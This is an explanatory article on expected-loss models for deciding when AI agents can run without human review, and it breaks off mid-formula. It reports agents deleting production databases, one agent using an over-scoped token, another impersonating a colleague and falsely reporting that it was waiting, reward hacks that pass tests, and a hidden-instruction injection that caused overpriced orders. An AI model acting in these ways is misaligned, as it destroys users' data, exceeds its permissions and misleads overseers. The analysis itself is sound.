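# Expected loss and human review of AI agents: ordinary task failures versus rare irreversible actions

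## Two kinds of agent failure and the question of human review

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, it can run code, change database records, send messages or make purchases. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its models, gives nearly the same definition. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a public consultation by the US standards body NIST, describes an agent as a generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that connects the model to its tools. It also notes that organisations can deploy agents with little or no human oversight.

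The usual safeguard against an agent's mistakes is human review, in which a person checks the agent's work either before an action runs or after the task is finished. In the first case, the agent proposes a command and waits for someone to approve it. In the second, the agent might work alone for an hour and then submit a set of proposed code changes (a "pull request"), which a programmer reads before adding it to the product. Review at the end is early enough to catch bad code, because the code does nothing until someone accepts it, but it is too late if the agent has already deleted a database while working.

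An agent runs without review when neither check takes place. This is attractive because review takes people's time, and approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, those with fewer than 50 sessions let every action through automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share passes 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so many seem to have changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising.

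In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automatic check would by default replace human approval of each action on most of the company's individual and team plans. Engineers at Adobe and Nuro, two customers that already worked this way, no longer approve each action but still receive finished pull requests to review.

### A failed patch and a deleted database

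Suppose a company asks its coding agent to fix a bug that puts the wrong date on invoices. The agent's first two patches fail the automated tests. After each failure, it reads the error message and tries again, and the third patch passes. The two failures used some computing time. If the agent had never succeeded, a programmer would have fixed the bug.

The next day, the same agent is clearing out old test data and runs a delete command on the production database, which holds the live customer records. The company has no backup, so neither trying again nor bringing in a better programmer can recover them.

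In an ordinary failure, the agent does a task wrongly or not at all, and someone can repair the harm. An irreversible harmful action does damage that is impossible or impractical to undo. An agent's catastrophe rate is the share of tasks in which it takes such an action. This rate can't be inferred from the ordinary failure rate, or vice versa. For example, an agent may complete its task perfectly but delete something important along the way, and the run would still be scored as a success.

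Something close to the second event happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, a Cursor coding agent, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it deleted the production database and its attached backups. Railway, which hosted the data, gave its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a token on the user's machine with access to the whole Railway account and used it to send a delete request. Railway's system carried it out at once, with no way to undo it, although the same deletion made through Railway's website would have waited 48 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that PocketOS's founder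 blamed this setup more than the model: the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so a single call deleted both.

Tom's Hardware reported that PocketOS got its data back. Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, and it has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. This was a near miss, because the agent would have sent the same request to a host with no spare copies, where the loss would have been permanent. A catastrophe rate therefore depends on both the agent and the systems it can reach, and changes to those systems can lower the rate without changing the model.

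Other cases fall in between. In July 2026 a developer gave a Claude Opus 5 agent access to the live database of a personal project, and the agent caused all 22 tables to be dropped while repairing the database's structure. Most of the content was later recovered or rebuilt, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*. A year earlier, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database covering more than 1,200 executives during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes (Fortune, 2025). Reports like these show that agents do such things, but not how often, because they don't include the number of tasks in which nothing went wrong.

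Irreversibility and harm are separate conditions. The non-profit Partnership on AI lists payments, deletions and sent messages among irreversible actions, and most sent messages harm nobody. Anthropic found that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool uses appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This suggests that actions that could cause permanent damage are a small part of what agents do. The figure does not estimate the rate of catastrophes, because a Claude model made the classifications and a single task can involve hundreds of tool uses.

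### Nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and each further nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. (For the rates in between, the number of nines is minus the base-ten logarithm of the failure rate, which makes 95% about 1.3 nines.)

Raising an agent's success rate from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it cuts failures over 100,000 tasks from 1,000 to 100. That noticeably reduces the work for whoever cleans up after the agent. At a 99.999% success rate, there would be one failure over the same number of tasks.

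Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described progress in AI products as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine, and that each additional nine takes the same amount of work. He estimated that his team got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla. He recalled that a perfect ride through Palo Alto in an early Waymo car around 2014 made him think self-driving was nearly solved, but he still considered it unfinished more than a decade later.

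If Karpathy is right, early gains in reliability are a poor guide to later ones, because raising an agent from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points and the same amount of work again adds only 0.9. But this is one engineer's rule of thumb from one field. Patel objected that much of self-driving's lost decade went to basic perception and common sense, which language models now have from the start. Karpathy was only partly persuaded. He thought the models still had many gaps and that software could go wrong in far more ways than driving.

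He said the rule holds only where the consequences of failure are too severe, which includes cars and serious production software but excludes a lot of casual programming. For cars, the consequence he had in mind was injury. A wrong turn is also a failure, but it injures nobody. The lesson from Tesla therefore leaves open which failures the nines should count for agents. An agent could have one nine of task success and six nines against irreversible harm, which would mean failing one task in ten and doing permanent damage in one in a million.

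Karpathy also suspected that driverless cars rely on remote operators more than passengers realise, which would mean the companies have moved the person out of sight. He admitted he was guessing about Waymo, but it is useful to apply the same suspicion to any claim that an agent works alone.

### What agents are waiting for

One view is that agents must complete tasks more reliably before people can stop checking them. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which five researchers sent to NIST on 9 March, states this view clearly. The researchers distinguish augmentation, where a human approves the agent's output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is final. Moderate reliability may be enough for augmentation. Without that approval step, an agent that succeeds on 90% of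 tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be unacceptable, however useful it was as an assistant. For autonomous work in domains where failure could damage critical infrastructure or public safety, the researchers expect agents will likely need three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%).

They wrote that no agent came close at the time, based on tests of models released up to late 2025. They also doubted that steady progress would close the gap within a few years, because the last percentage points are much harder to gain than the first, which is also Karpathy's point. The range is a judgement with no calculation in the submission to support it, and the upper end allows a hundred times fewer failures than the lower end.

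Ordinary failures are arguably worth counting even if each one is small, because they are common and, without a reviewer, each one goes straight to a customer or into the next piece of work. They may also lead to the rare, irreversible kind. By Railway's account, the PocketOS agent deleted the database as a step towards fixing something unrelated. An agent that got stuck less often might have fewer occasions to try something drastic.

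The rival view is that the rate of catastrophic failures determines whether agents can work without human review. On this view, ordinary failures do little harm because tests catch many of them, the agent can try again, and people can repair what the tests miss. An agent could then fail one task in ten and still work alone, provided that it almost never does anything irreversible. A reviewer could still be necessary for an agent that fails one task in a thousand if that one failure might destroy the customer database.

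The Princeton group also supplies much of the case for this view. Its submission argues that standard accuracy scores cannot distinguish a mostly safe agent from one whose rare failures do irreversible harm. The research behind the submission, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. The paper cites aviation, where the US regulator's target of one per billion flight hours applies specifically to catastrophic errors. *New Paper*, a post on the group's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of a coworker, whom people consider reliable partly because their mistakes are more likely to be fixable than catastrophic.

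Anthropic's change of default follows similar reasoning. The automatic check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and the company defended the change mainly with evidence on how many dangerous commands the check stops compared with human approvers. It did not argue that the agent now completes enough of its tasks. The example supports this reasoning less than it may seem to, because Anthropic sells the product, replaced human approval with another check, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

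*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to NIST's consultation widely agreed that security concerns are a barrier to the adoption of agents. If the obstacle to adoption is task success, companies mostly have to wait for better models. If it is the catastrophe rate, they could already let a mediocre agent work alone on tasks where it cannot do lasting damage, but they should have a person supervise even an excellent agent on tasks where lasting damage is possible.

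### Expected loss

The two views disagree about quantities, so it helps to add up frequent small losses and rare large ones. Expected loss does this by multiplying the probability of each bad outcome by its severity and adding the results. Rabanser and colleagues use the same product for their safety score, and take it from the classical treatment of risk in engineering.

Suppose a cyclist parks a $1,000 bicycle in town every day. A tyre goes flat one day in twenty and costs $10 to repair, and a thief takes the bicycle one day in a thousand. Flat tyres cost an average of 1/20 × $10, or 50 cents a day, and theft costs an average of 1/1,000 × $1,000, or $1 a day. Theft is fifty times rarer than a flat tyre but accounts for two thirds of the expected daily loss of $1.50.

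Now a guarded bicycle park opens nearby, charges 75 cents a day and prevents all theft. The cyclist should pay, since the guard saves $1 a day on average. Puncture-proof tyres would be nice to have but would not change that decision. But if theft fell to one day in two thousand, the guard would save only 50 cents a day, and the cyclist could park in the street.

The answer changes with the numbers. If the bicycle is an old one worth $100, theft costs 10 cents a day even at the original rate, so flat tyres account for more of the loss and the guard is a waste of money. We can't tell which loss matters more just from how frequent or dramatic it is.

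Like the guard, human review costs money every day, whether or not anything goes wrong. Unlike the guard, a reviewer may catch or miss failures of both kinds. This makes the calculation for agents a little longer, and the rate of either kind of failure could determine when human review can be removed.

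## The break-even calculation for removing review

Removing review saves money when the reviewer's time costs more than the losses the reviewer would have prevented.

For a single task, let f be the probability of an ordinary failure and c the extra cost if review doesn't catch it. Let q be the probability of an irreversible harmful action (the agent's catastrophe rate) and C the average loss from such an action. Without review, the company can expect to lose f × c + q × C per task.

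With review, it pays r for the reviewer's time. The reviewer catches a share d_f of ordinary failures and a share d_q of irreversible actions before they do damage. The company still loses money on the ones that get past, and those losses average (1 − d_f) × f × c + (1 − d_q) × q × C. Subtracting them from the losses without review gives the amount the reviewer saves. Removing review therefore pays when

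r > d_f × f × c + d_q × q × C

and the break-even point is where the two sides are equal.

It is easy to overestimate c by including costs that the company would pay with or without review. Suppose the agent's patch for the invoice bug is wrong and redoing it costs $20. The company pays that $20 whether the reviewer notices the error or a customer notices it a week later. If the customer notices it, the company also pays for $10 of staff time to apologise and send a corrected invoice. Only this $10 depends on review, so c is $10 rather than $30.

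### A worked example

Suppose a review costs $5, an uncaught ordinary failure costs an extra $10, the agent fails 10% of its tasks, and an irreversible action costs $1 million on average. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 80% of both kinds of failure, although real catch rates need measuring.

The reviewer saves 0.8 × 0.1 × $10, or 80 cents a task, by catching ordinary failures. To be worth $5 a task, the reviewer must save another $4.20 by stopping irreversible actions. The break-even catastrophe rate, q, solves 0.8 × q × $1,000,000 = $4.20, so it is 5.25 in a million, or about one task in 190,000. If the agent's rate is lower than this, the company should remove review.

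At exactly that rate, a company running 100,000 tasks a year would save $500,000 on reviewers and lose an extra $500,000, of which $420,000 would come from irreversible actions. That $420,000 is an average, because these losses would come $1 million at a time, about every two years without reviewers and every nine or ten years with them.

If the agent never fails in the ordinary way, the reviewer no longer saves the 80 cents from catching those failures. The reviewer then has to save the whole $5 by stopping irreversible actions, and the break-even q rises only slightly, to 6.25 in a million. A company whose agent has a catastrophe rate of 20 in a million needs reviewers both before and after that improvement. By contrast, an agent that never took irreversible actions could fail up to 62.5% of its tasks before review paid for itself.

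Ordinary failures matter so little here because they are cheap. If each uncaught one cost an extra $50, catching them would save $4 a task and the break-even q would fall to 1.25 in a million. Above $62.50, ordinary failures would justify review however safe the agent was. C matters at least as much: if the average irreversible loss were $10 million, the break-even q would be ten times lower. (If C is unknown or has no limit, the formula gives no usable threshold.)

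The $5 for review may also be too low. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models how AI affects the flow of work through an office, adds a congestion cost to reviewers' time, because every minute spent checking an AI draft keeps other tasks waiting. If waiting added $3 to each review in the example, the break-even q would rise to 9 in a million. The congestion cost falls when reviewers have less work, so a company that stops reviewing some tasks makes it cheaper to review the rest.

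### Nines and the binding constraint

If the reviewer catches the same share of both kinds of failure, review prevents equal expected loss from each when f × c = q × C. In the example, C is 100,000 times c, so q has to be 100,000 times smaller than f, which is five more nines of reliability. For an agent with 90% task success (one nine), this means a catastrophe rate of one in a million (six nines). In general, the number of extra nines is log10(C/c).

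An extra nine of reliability removes 90% of one kind of loss, so it is worth most where the loss is largest. Without review, an agent that fails 10% of tasks and has a catastrophe rate of 10 in a million loses an average of $1 per task through ordinary failures and $10 through irreversible actions. Another nine of task success saves 90 cents a task, while another nine against irreversible actions saves $9. If each nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy estimated, the developer should work on preventing irreversible actions first.

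The table shows how much of these losses a reviewer would prevent, and what the company should do when a review costs $5.

| Ordinary failure rate | Catastrophe rate | Ordinary losses prevented | Irreversible losses prevented | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 in a million | $0.80 | $8.00 | $8.80 | Keep review |
| 1% | 10 in a million | $0.08 | $8.00 | $8.08 | Keep review |
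| 10% | 1 in a million | $0.80 | $0.80 | $1.60 | Remove review |
| 1% | 1 in a million | $0.08 | $0.80 | $0.88 | Remove review |

The total is also the highest price worth paying for a review. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) derive a similar break-even price in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* for systems that classify cases such as possible fraud. They divide the total savings from avoided errors by the share of cases sent to a person, because their systems send only the ambiguous ones.

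For an agent that currently needs review, a failure rate is the binding constraint if lowering it alone could make review unnecessary, but lowering the other rate alone, even to zero, could not. In the table's top row, the catastrophe rate is binding because eliminating ordinary failures would still leave $8 of preventable losses, while eliminating irreversible actions would leave only 80 cents. In general, the catastrophe rate is binding when d_q × q × C is at least r and d_f × f × c is below r. The ordinary failure rate is binding when the reverse is true. For example, if c were $100 and the catastrophe rate were one in a million, a reviewer would save $8 on ordinary failures and 80 cents on irreversible actions.

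Sometimes neither rate is high enough to justify review by itself. An agent that fails half its tasks and has a catastrophe rate of 5 in a million causes $4 of preventable losses of each kind. The $8 total justifies a $5 review, but the developer could remove the review after eliminating either kind of loss. If each kind came to more than $5, the developer would have to reduce both.

This calculation assumes that one rate can change while the other stays the same. The expected losses can still be added if the same tasks tend to go wrong in both ways, but lowering one rate might also lower the other. The PocketOS agent deleted a database while trying to get past an unrelated problem. Suppose one in every 10,000 ordinary failures ends like that, and irreversible actions have no other cause. An agent that fails 10% of tasks then has a catastrophe rate of 10 in a million, and cutting ordinary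 failures to 1% also cuts catastrophes to one in a million. Better task success would then make review unnecessary, although nearly all of the saving would come from fewer deleted databases.

### Whether the agent is worth running at all

The break-even formula only compares running the agent with and without a reviewer, so a company can work out that review isn't worth its cost and still be wrong to run the agent. Running the agent is worthwhile only if its value per task is greater than its remaining losses plus the cost of any review. Value here means what the finished work is worth after subtracting the cost of computing and of redoing failed tasks. The $20 for redoing the patch therefore counts in deciding whether to run the agent, although it didn't affect the decision about review.

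Suppose each task is worth $3 and the catastrophe rate is 4 in a million, with everything else as in the base example. A reviewer would prevent an average of $4 in losses per task but cost $5, so review doesn't pay. But without review, the agent's ordinary failures cost $1 per task and its irreversible actions cost $4. The company therefore loses $2 per task on average, and would lose $3 with a reviewer. It should leave the task undone or find another way to do it.

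If each task is worth $20, the agent should work alone when its catastrophe rate is below 5.25 in a million, and with a reviewer when the rate is between 5.25 and 74 in a million. Above 74 in a million, the catastrophes that the reviewer misses cause losses too large to justify using the agent. For tasks worth less than $6.25, a reviewed agent isn't worth running at any catastrophe rate, so the company should either let the agent work alone or not use it.

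Review can also cost more than it saves because the reviewer can't prevent the most expensive failures. Suppose a reviewer reads the agent's work only after it is finished, too late to stop any irreversible actions. Even if the agent destroyed something worth $1 million once in 10,000 tasks, the reviewer would save only the 80 cents from ordinary failures. The company would be right to stop paying for that review, but it would be reckless to conclude that the agent could work alone.

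*READY or Not* (2026), a study of when businesses can rely on agents, examines companies that set a reliability target instead of minimising cost. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases sent to a person rose by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a person, which amounts to not deploying the agent. Under the expected-loss rule, by contrast, companies send fewer cases to weaker reviewers. If catch rates in the base example fell from 80% to 40%, the break-even q would rise to 11.5 in a million, and companies would remove review from agents that were no safer than before.

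The failure rate at which an agent stops being worth running also varies greatly by type of failure. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for delivery robots, calculates the rate at which each kind of failure would use up the $3.49 that a robot earns per run, assuming nothing else goes wrong. Timeouts and calls for physical assistance could affect half of all runs before that happened, but collisions with property could affect only 3.0% and contacts causing serious injury only 0.12%. These are limits on profitability, not acceptable rates of injury. A robot that seriously injured someone once in a thousand runs would be under the limit because the calculation includes only the operator's costs.

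Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, guards against this by requiring an agent to pass separate checks on risk and value, so that no amount of value makes up for failing the check on risk. In one invented scenario, 1% of an agent's refunds are unsafe, each unsafe refund costs $200, and the company will accept $300,000 of such losses a year. At 300 refunds a day, the expected annual loss is $219,000, so the agent passes the risk check without review. At 1,644 refunds a day, the expected loss is $1.2 million, and reviewers would have to catch 75% of the unsafe refunds to bring it within the limit. The company can review only 600 refunds a day, and its reviewers catch 85% of the unsafe refunds they see, so they would stop only 31% of all unsafe refunds.

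The break-even formula gives the same answer at both volumes. A review saves an average of 0.85 × 0.01 × $200, or $1.70, per refund, and is worthwhile if it costs less than that. So even at 300 refunds a day, when the company could tolerate the losses, a cheap review might save it money. An annual limit is most useful where the company benefits from the agent but others bear the losses, such as customers whose records the agent deletes.

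### Reviewing everything, nothing or only the doubtful cases

The base formula treats every task as equally risky, so the best choice is to review all of them or none. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who worked on industrial quality control, described the same choice for factories in *Out of the Crisis*, which Michel Baudin's blog (2017) dates to 1986. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective one. Otherwise, it should inspect only enough samples to know that the defect rate is stable. The price of a replacement part doesn't affect the choice, since the factory pays it whether it finds the defect before or after assembly.

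SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) works through two examples from the book. A television manufacturer spent 30 cents testing each circuit, and a bad one cost $30 to fix later, so testing would have paid only if more than 1% were bad. The actual share was 0.015%, and the company was wasting almost $18 per television. A department store could check a transaction for 25 cents or correct a mistake later for $500, so checking would pay if more than one transaction in 2,000 had a mistake. The actual rate was one in 1,000, so the store was right to check them all. At that same rate, the television manufacturer would still have lost money by testing every circuit.

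Deming's rule needs a stable process. Papadakis, a manufacturing engineer who examined several factory cases, wrote that the rule critically assumes the factory monitors production continuously and keeps out any batch made while the process was out of control. Deming wanted to improve production until inspection could stop, but in several of these cases the factory never reached that point and had to keep inspecting everything. Stability is also a shaky assumption for agents, whose failure rates could change whenever a developer updates the model or connects a new tool.

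If some tasks are visibly riskier than others, it is better to review only the riskier ones. This idea goes back to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition, which includes getting machines to read printed characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a system that can either answer or reject a case, and works out how the error rate falls as the system rejects more. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on rejection to this paper and one by Hellman from the same year, and notes that a rejected case can go to a human expert.

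*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the modern form of Chow's rule. If a rejection costs some fraction of what an error costs, the system should reject a case whenever the probability that its best answer is wrong is at least that fraction. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same comparison to AI answers. An answer with a 30% chance of being faulty should go to a reviewer if review costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%. The break-even formula reduces to this rule when there is one kind of failure and the reviewer catches every instance of it. Review is then worthwhile when the failure probability f is greater than r/c, the cost of review divided by the loss from a failure.

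Chow's rule needs a probability for each case, while Deming's needs only an average. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed complete knowledge of these probabilities, which people rarely have in real problems. It also cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are substantially wrong.

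Chow's rule can still do well when the model's confidence estimates are good. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested it on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm migrating salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day costs 100 times as much as an expert review, and a false alarm three times as much. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction that the water is safe then needs checking if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a prediction of danger needs checking only if that chance is above 33%. Chow's rule, using the model's own confidence, cost the equivalent of 0.416 reviews a day. A method that used a more elaborate risk estimate cost 0.567, even though it was slightly better at ranking which predictions were likely to be wrong.

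One reason is that the elaborate estimator had to pick out risks of around 1% after training on only 1,195 examples. Choosing which agent tasks to review would be much harder. In the base example, a task needs review if its chance of an irreversible action is above roughly 5 in a million, and no one is likely to estimate that precisely for individual tasks. A practical substitute is to sort tasks by what they could damage and review the ones where the agent has access to something irreplaceable.

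### Three recent models

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) adapts the rule to software that reads figures from invoices and bank statements. Review pays if the probability of an error exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss from an error, plus the error rate that remains after review. Suppose review costs $5, an error costs $100 and 2% of figures are still wrong after a person checks them. Review then pays if the software is wrong more than 7% of the time. If an error cost only $4, review would never pay because it would cost more than the error.

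This becomes the break-even formula for one kind of failure if the remaining errors are the ones the reviewer missed. But Lonkar's version also allows for a reviewer who introduces mistakes, which the formula with catch rates leaves out. If 2% of figures are wrong after review whatever the software does, checking software that is wrong only 1% of the time makes the results worse, even if the check is free. Yu and colleagues found this effect in their river data, where sending doubtful cases to a reviewer raised accuracy only if the reviewer was right more than about 93% of the time.

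Lonkar's model requires someone to know the loss, the review cost and the reviewer's error rate. He warns that correlated errors, queues and differences in reviewers' skill could complicate the model. The paper is theoretical and does not test the rule on real reviewers.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split expected loss into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the average severity of the harm. Review lowers the second of these. In their example, an AI system that assesses loan applications fails on 3% of them, and each failure that causes harm costs $50,000. With little oversight, 85% of failures cause harm and the expected loss is $1,275 per application. With human review, those figures fall to 15% and $225. Review therefore saves $1,050 per application and costs about $100. If the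 failure rate were ten times lower, review would save $105, still slightly more than it costs.

The paper also treats automation as a matter of degree. The best level is where a little more automation would save exactly as much in running and oversight costs as it would add in expected loss. To find that level, a company would need to know how quickly harm increases as human oversight decreases, and the paper leaves measuring this to future work.

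Their central assumption is that the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation. They give a possible counterexample. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes when faulty software placed orders automatically, and the high level of automation may have discouraged testing. Automation could also have the opposite effect, if people test an agent more carefully because nobody will be checking its work. In either case, a failure rate measured under review would be the wrong rate to use when deciding whether to remove review.

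Using one average severity can also mislead when failures differ as much as they do for agents. At the break-even point in the base example, the expected loss from an unreviewed agent is $6.25 per task, with $1 from ordinary failures and $5.25 from irreversible actions. Halving the number of ordinary failures reduces the expected loss only to $5.75. Because almost every failure is ordinary, it also roughly halves the total failure rate, so a calculation that kept the same average severity would put the loss at about $3.13. That estimate is too low because the remaining failures are more severe on average.

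Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, drop the assumption that failures are independent. In their example, a purchasing agent reads a vendor's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival's prices, then places forty overpriced orders before anyone looks at them. A clerk who misread the page would have placed only one bad order.

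In their model, a is the share of actions that the agent takes without review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action when errors don't spread, and β is how strongly they spread. Using r for the cost of a review, the average cost per action is

r × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

If β is zero, the cheapest choice is to review everything or nothing, as in Deming's rule. If β is positive, errors spread and each unreviewed action makes the others more dangerous. The best share to leave unreviewed can then lie in between, at (r − h)/(2 × β × h), where r is the review cost. With β at 1.5, this share is 78% for an agent whose h is roughly 30% of the review cost and 8% for one whose h is 80% of it. Once h exceeds the review cost, a person should check everything.

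The model can reverse the base formula's answer. An agent that fails 10% of tasks and has a catastrophe rate of one in a million causes $1.60 of preventable losses per task, so under the base formula, removing a $5 review saves money. With h = $1.60 and β = 1.5, the model's best policy is to keep reviewing about 29% of tasks. This costs $3.80 per task, slightly less than the $4.00 for no review, while full review costs $5.00. Even with this much spreading, removing review entirely is cheapest when h is below $1.25.

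The value of 1.5 is only an illustration. Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated how far errors spread in a real deployment, or the expected harm of an unreviewed action. Their formula assumes that a reviewed action does no harm, so a company with imperfect reviewers would need to include their catch rates.

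## Ordinary failures: retries, checking and long tasks

An ordinary failure causes little loss if someone notices it, no damage remains, and another attempt can succeed. The two failed invoice patches met all three conditions.

Let a be the cost of one attempt, v the cost of checking it, and p the probability that an attempt succeeds. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is

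(a + v)/p

Suppose each attempt at the patch costs $20 and running the tests costs $1. At a 90% success rate, a working patch costs an average of $21/0.9, or $23.33. Raising the success rate to 99% cuts this to $21.21. An agent that failed half its attempts would cost $42 per working patch, which could still be much cheaper than a programmer.

Retries also lower the failure rate that matters for review. A person who reads finished work can only catch the errors still in it, so f in the break-even formula should be the share of tasks that are still wrong after the agent finishes testing and retrying. If the tests caught every error and the agent retried until its work passed, f would be zero even for the agent that fails half its attempts.

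This arithmetic assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before, that the check is always right, that a failed attempt leaves nothing to clean up, and that there is time to try again. Each retry also gives the agent another chance to do something irreversible, which the arithmetic leaves out.

### Failures that repeat

Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both average 90% on a single attempt, but only the first benefits from retries. One retry raises its success rate to 99%, and a second raises it to 99.9%. This is why Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency between runs separately from accuracy.

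Real agents fall somewhere in between. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. (METR usually runs each task six times, so an agent might occasionally succeed on a task that looks hopeless.)

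If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its first attempts succeed on 50% of all tasks. One retry raises this to 58%, compared with 75% if failures were purely random, and more retries cannot raise it above 67%. The next attempt has a one in six chance of success after one failure and a one in ten chance after two. At $21 an attempt, each success on a first retry costs $126 on average, compared with $42 on a first attempt.

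An agent with no retry limit would keep spending money on tasks it can't do. After one or two failures, it is usually better to give the task to a person or a different model.

Knowing in advance which tasks the agent will fail is better still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models), as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Sending most of these inference tasks to people would probably help more than having the agents retry them.

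### Errors that pass the check

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and gets 900 right. If the checker passes all the right results and 10% of the wrong ones, it accepts 910 results, of which 10, or about 1.1%, are wrong. Retrying the rejected attempts doesn't lower this share when failures are random, because the new attempts fail at the same rate.

If the agent failed a tenth as often, the share would fall to 0.1%. A checker that passed only 1% of wrong results would have the same effect, and writing better tests may be easier than building a better agent.

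In the base example, automated tests this good would cut f from 10% to 1.1%. The reviewer's savings on ordinary failures would fall from 80 cents a task to 9 cents, and the break-even catastrophe rate would rise to about 6.1 in a million. These figures may still overstate the reviewer's value, because they assume that a person catches 80% of the errors the tests miss.

Retrying lets more wrong answers through if the agent fails the same tasks every time. Each attempt at a task it can't do gives a wrong answer another 10% chance of passing the check. The checker has accepted a wrong answer on 27% of these tasks after three attempts, and on 65% after ten. With unlimited retries it eventually accepts one on all of them, so an agent that can't do 10% of its tasks ends up with 10% of its accepted work wrong, as if there were no checker.

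Automated tests miss real problems. METR looks for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a passing score without properly doing the task, and has several people examine the suspicious runs. It also found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when automated tests score it.

### Errors that come to light late

An uncaught error becomes more expensive as other work comes to depend on it. The $10 for a wrongly dated invoice covers only an apology and a correction. If an accountant has already used the invoices to prepare a tax return, the company has to correct the return too. If the cost doubled every week, it would pass $62.50, the point at which ordinary failures alone justify review, in less than three weeks.

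OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Readers could check those results soon after publication, but a mistake in a company's internal data might go unnoticed for much longer.

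Errors can also stay hidden within a single run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it showed was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These figures don't measure how often agents recover, because the sample contains only failed runs. The annotations also came from a Claude model, although the researchers compared them with human labels where they had them.

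Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An administrator could easily change the account's name back, but restarting the task wouldn't undo the change.

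### Long tasks and the half-life model

Small error rates add up over many steps. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any failed step ruins the result, the agent completes the task 37% of the time. It needs a 99.9% success rate per step to complete 90% of such tasks, and 99.99% to complete 99%. For a 100-step task, the error rate per step must therefore be about 100 times lower than the failure rate the company will accept for the whole task.

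The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. If this chance, called the hazard rate, is constant, the agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It succeeds on a quarter of tasks twice that long and an eighth of tasks three times that long. High reliability is then possible only on much shorter tasks. An agent succeeds 80% of the time at about a third of its half-life, and 99% of the time at 1/69 of it.

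Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a parameter k to the model. If H is the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

0.5^((t/H)^k)
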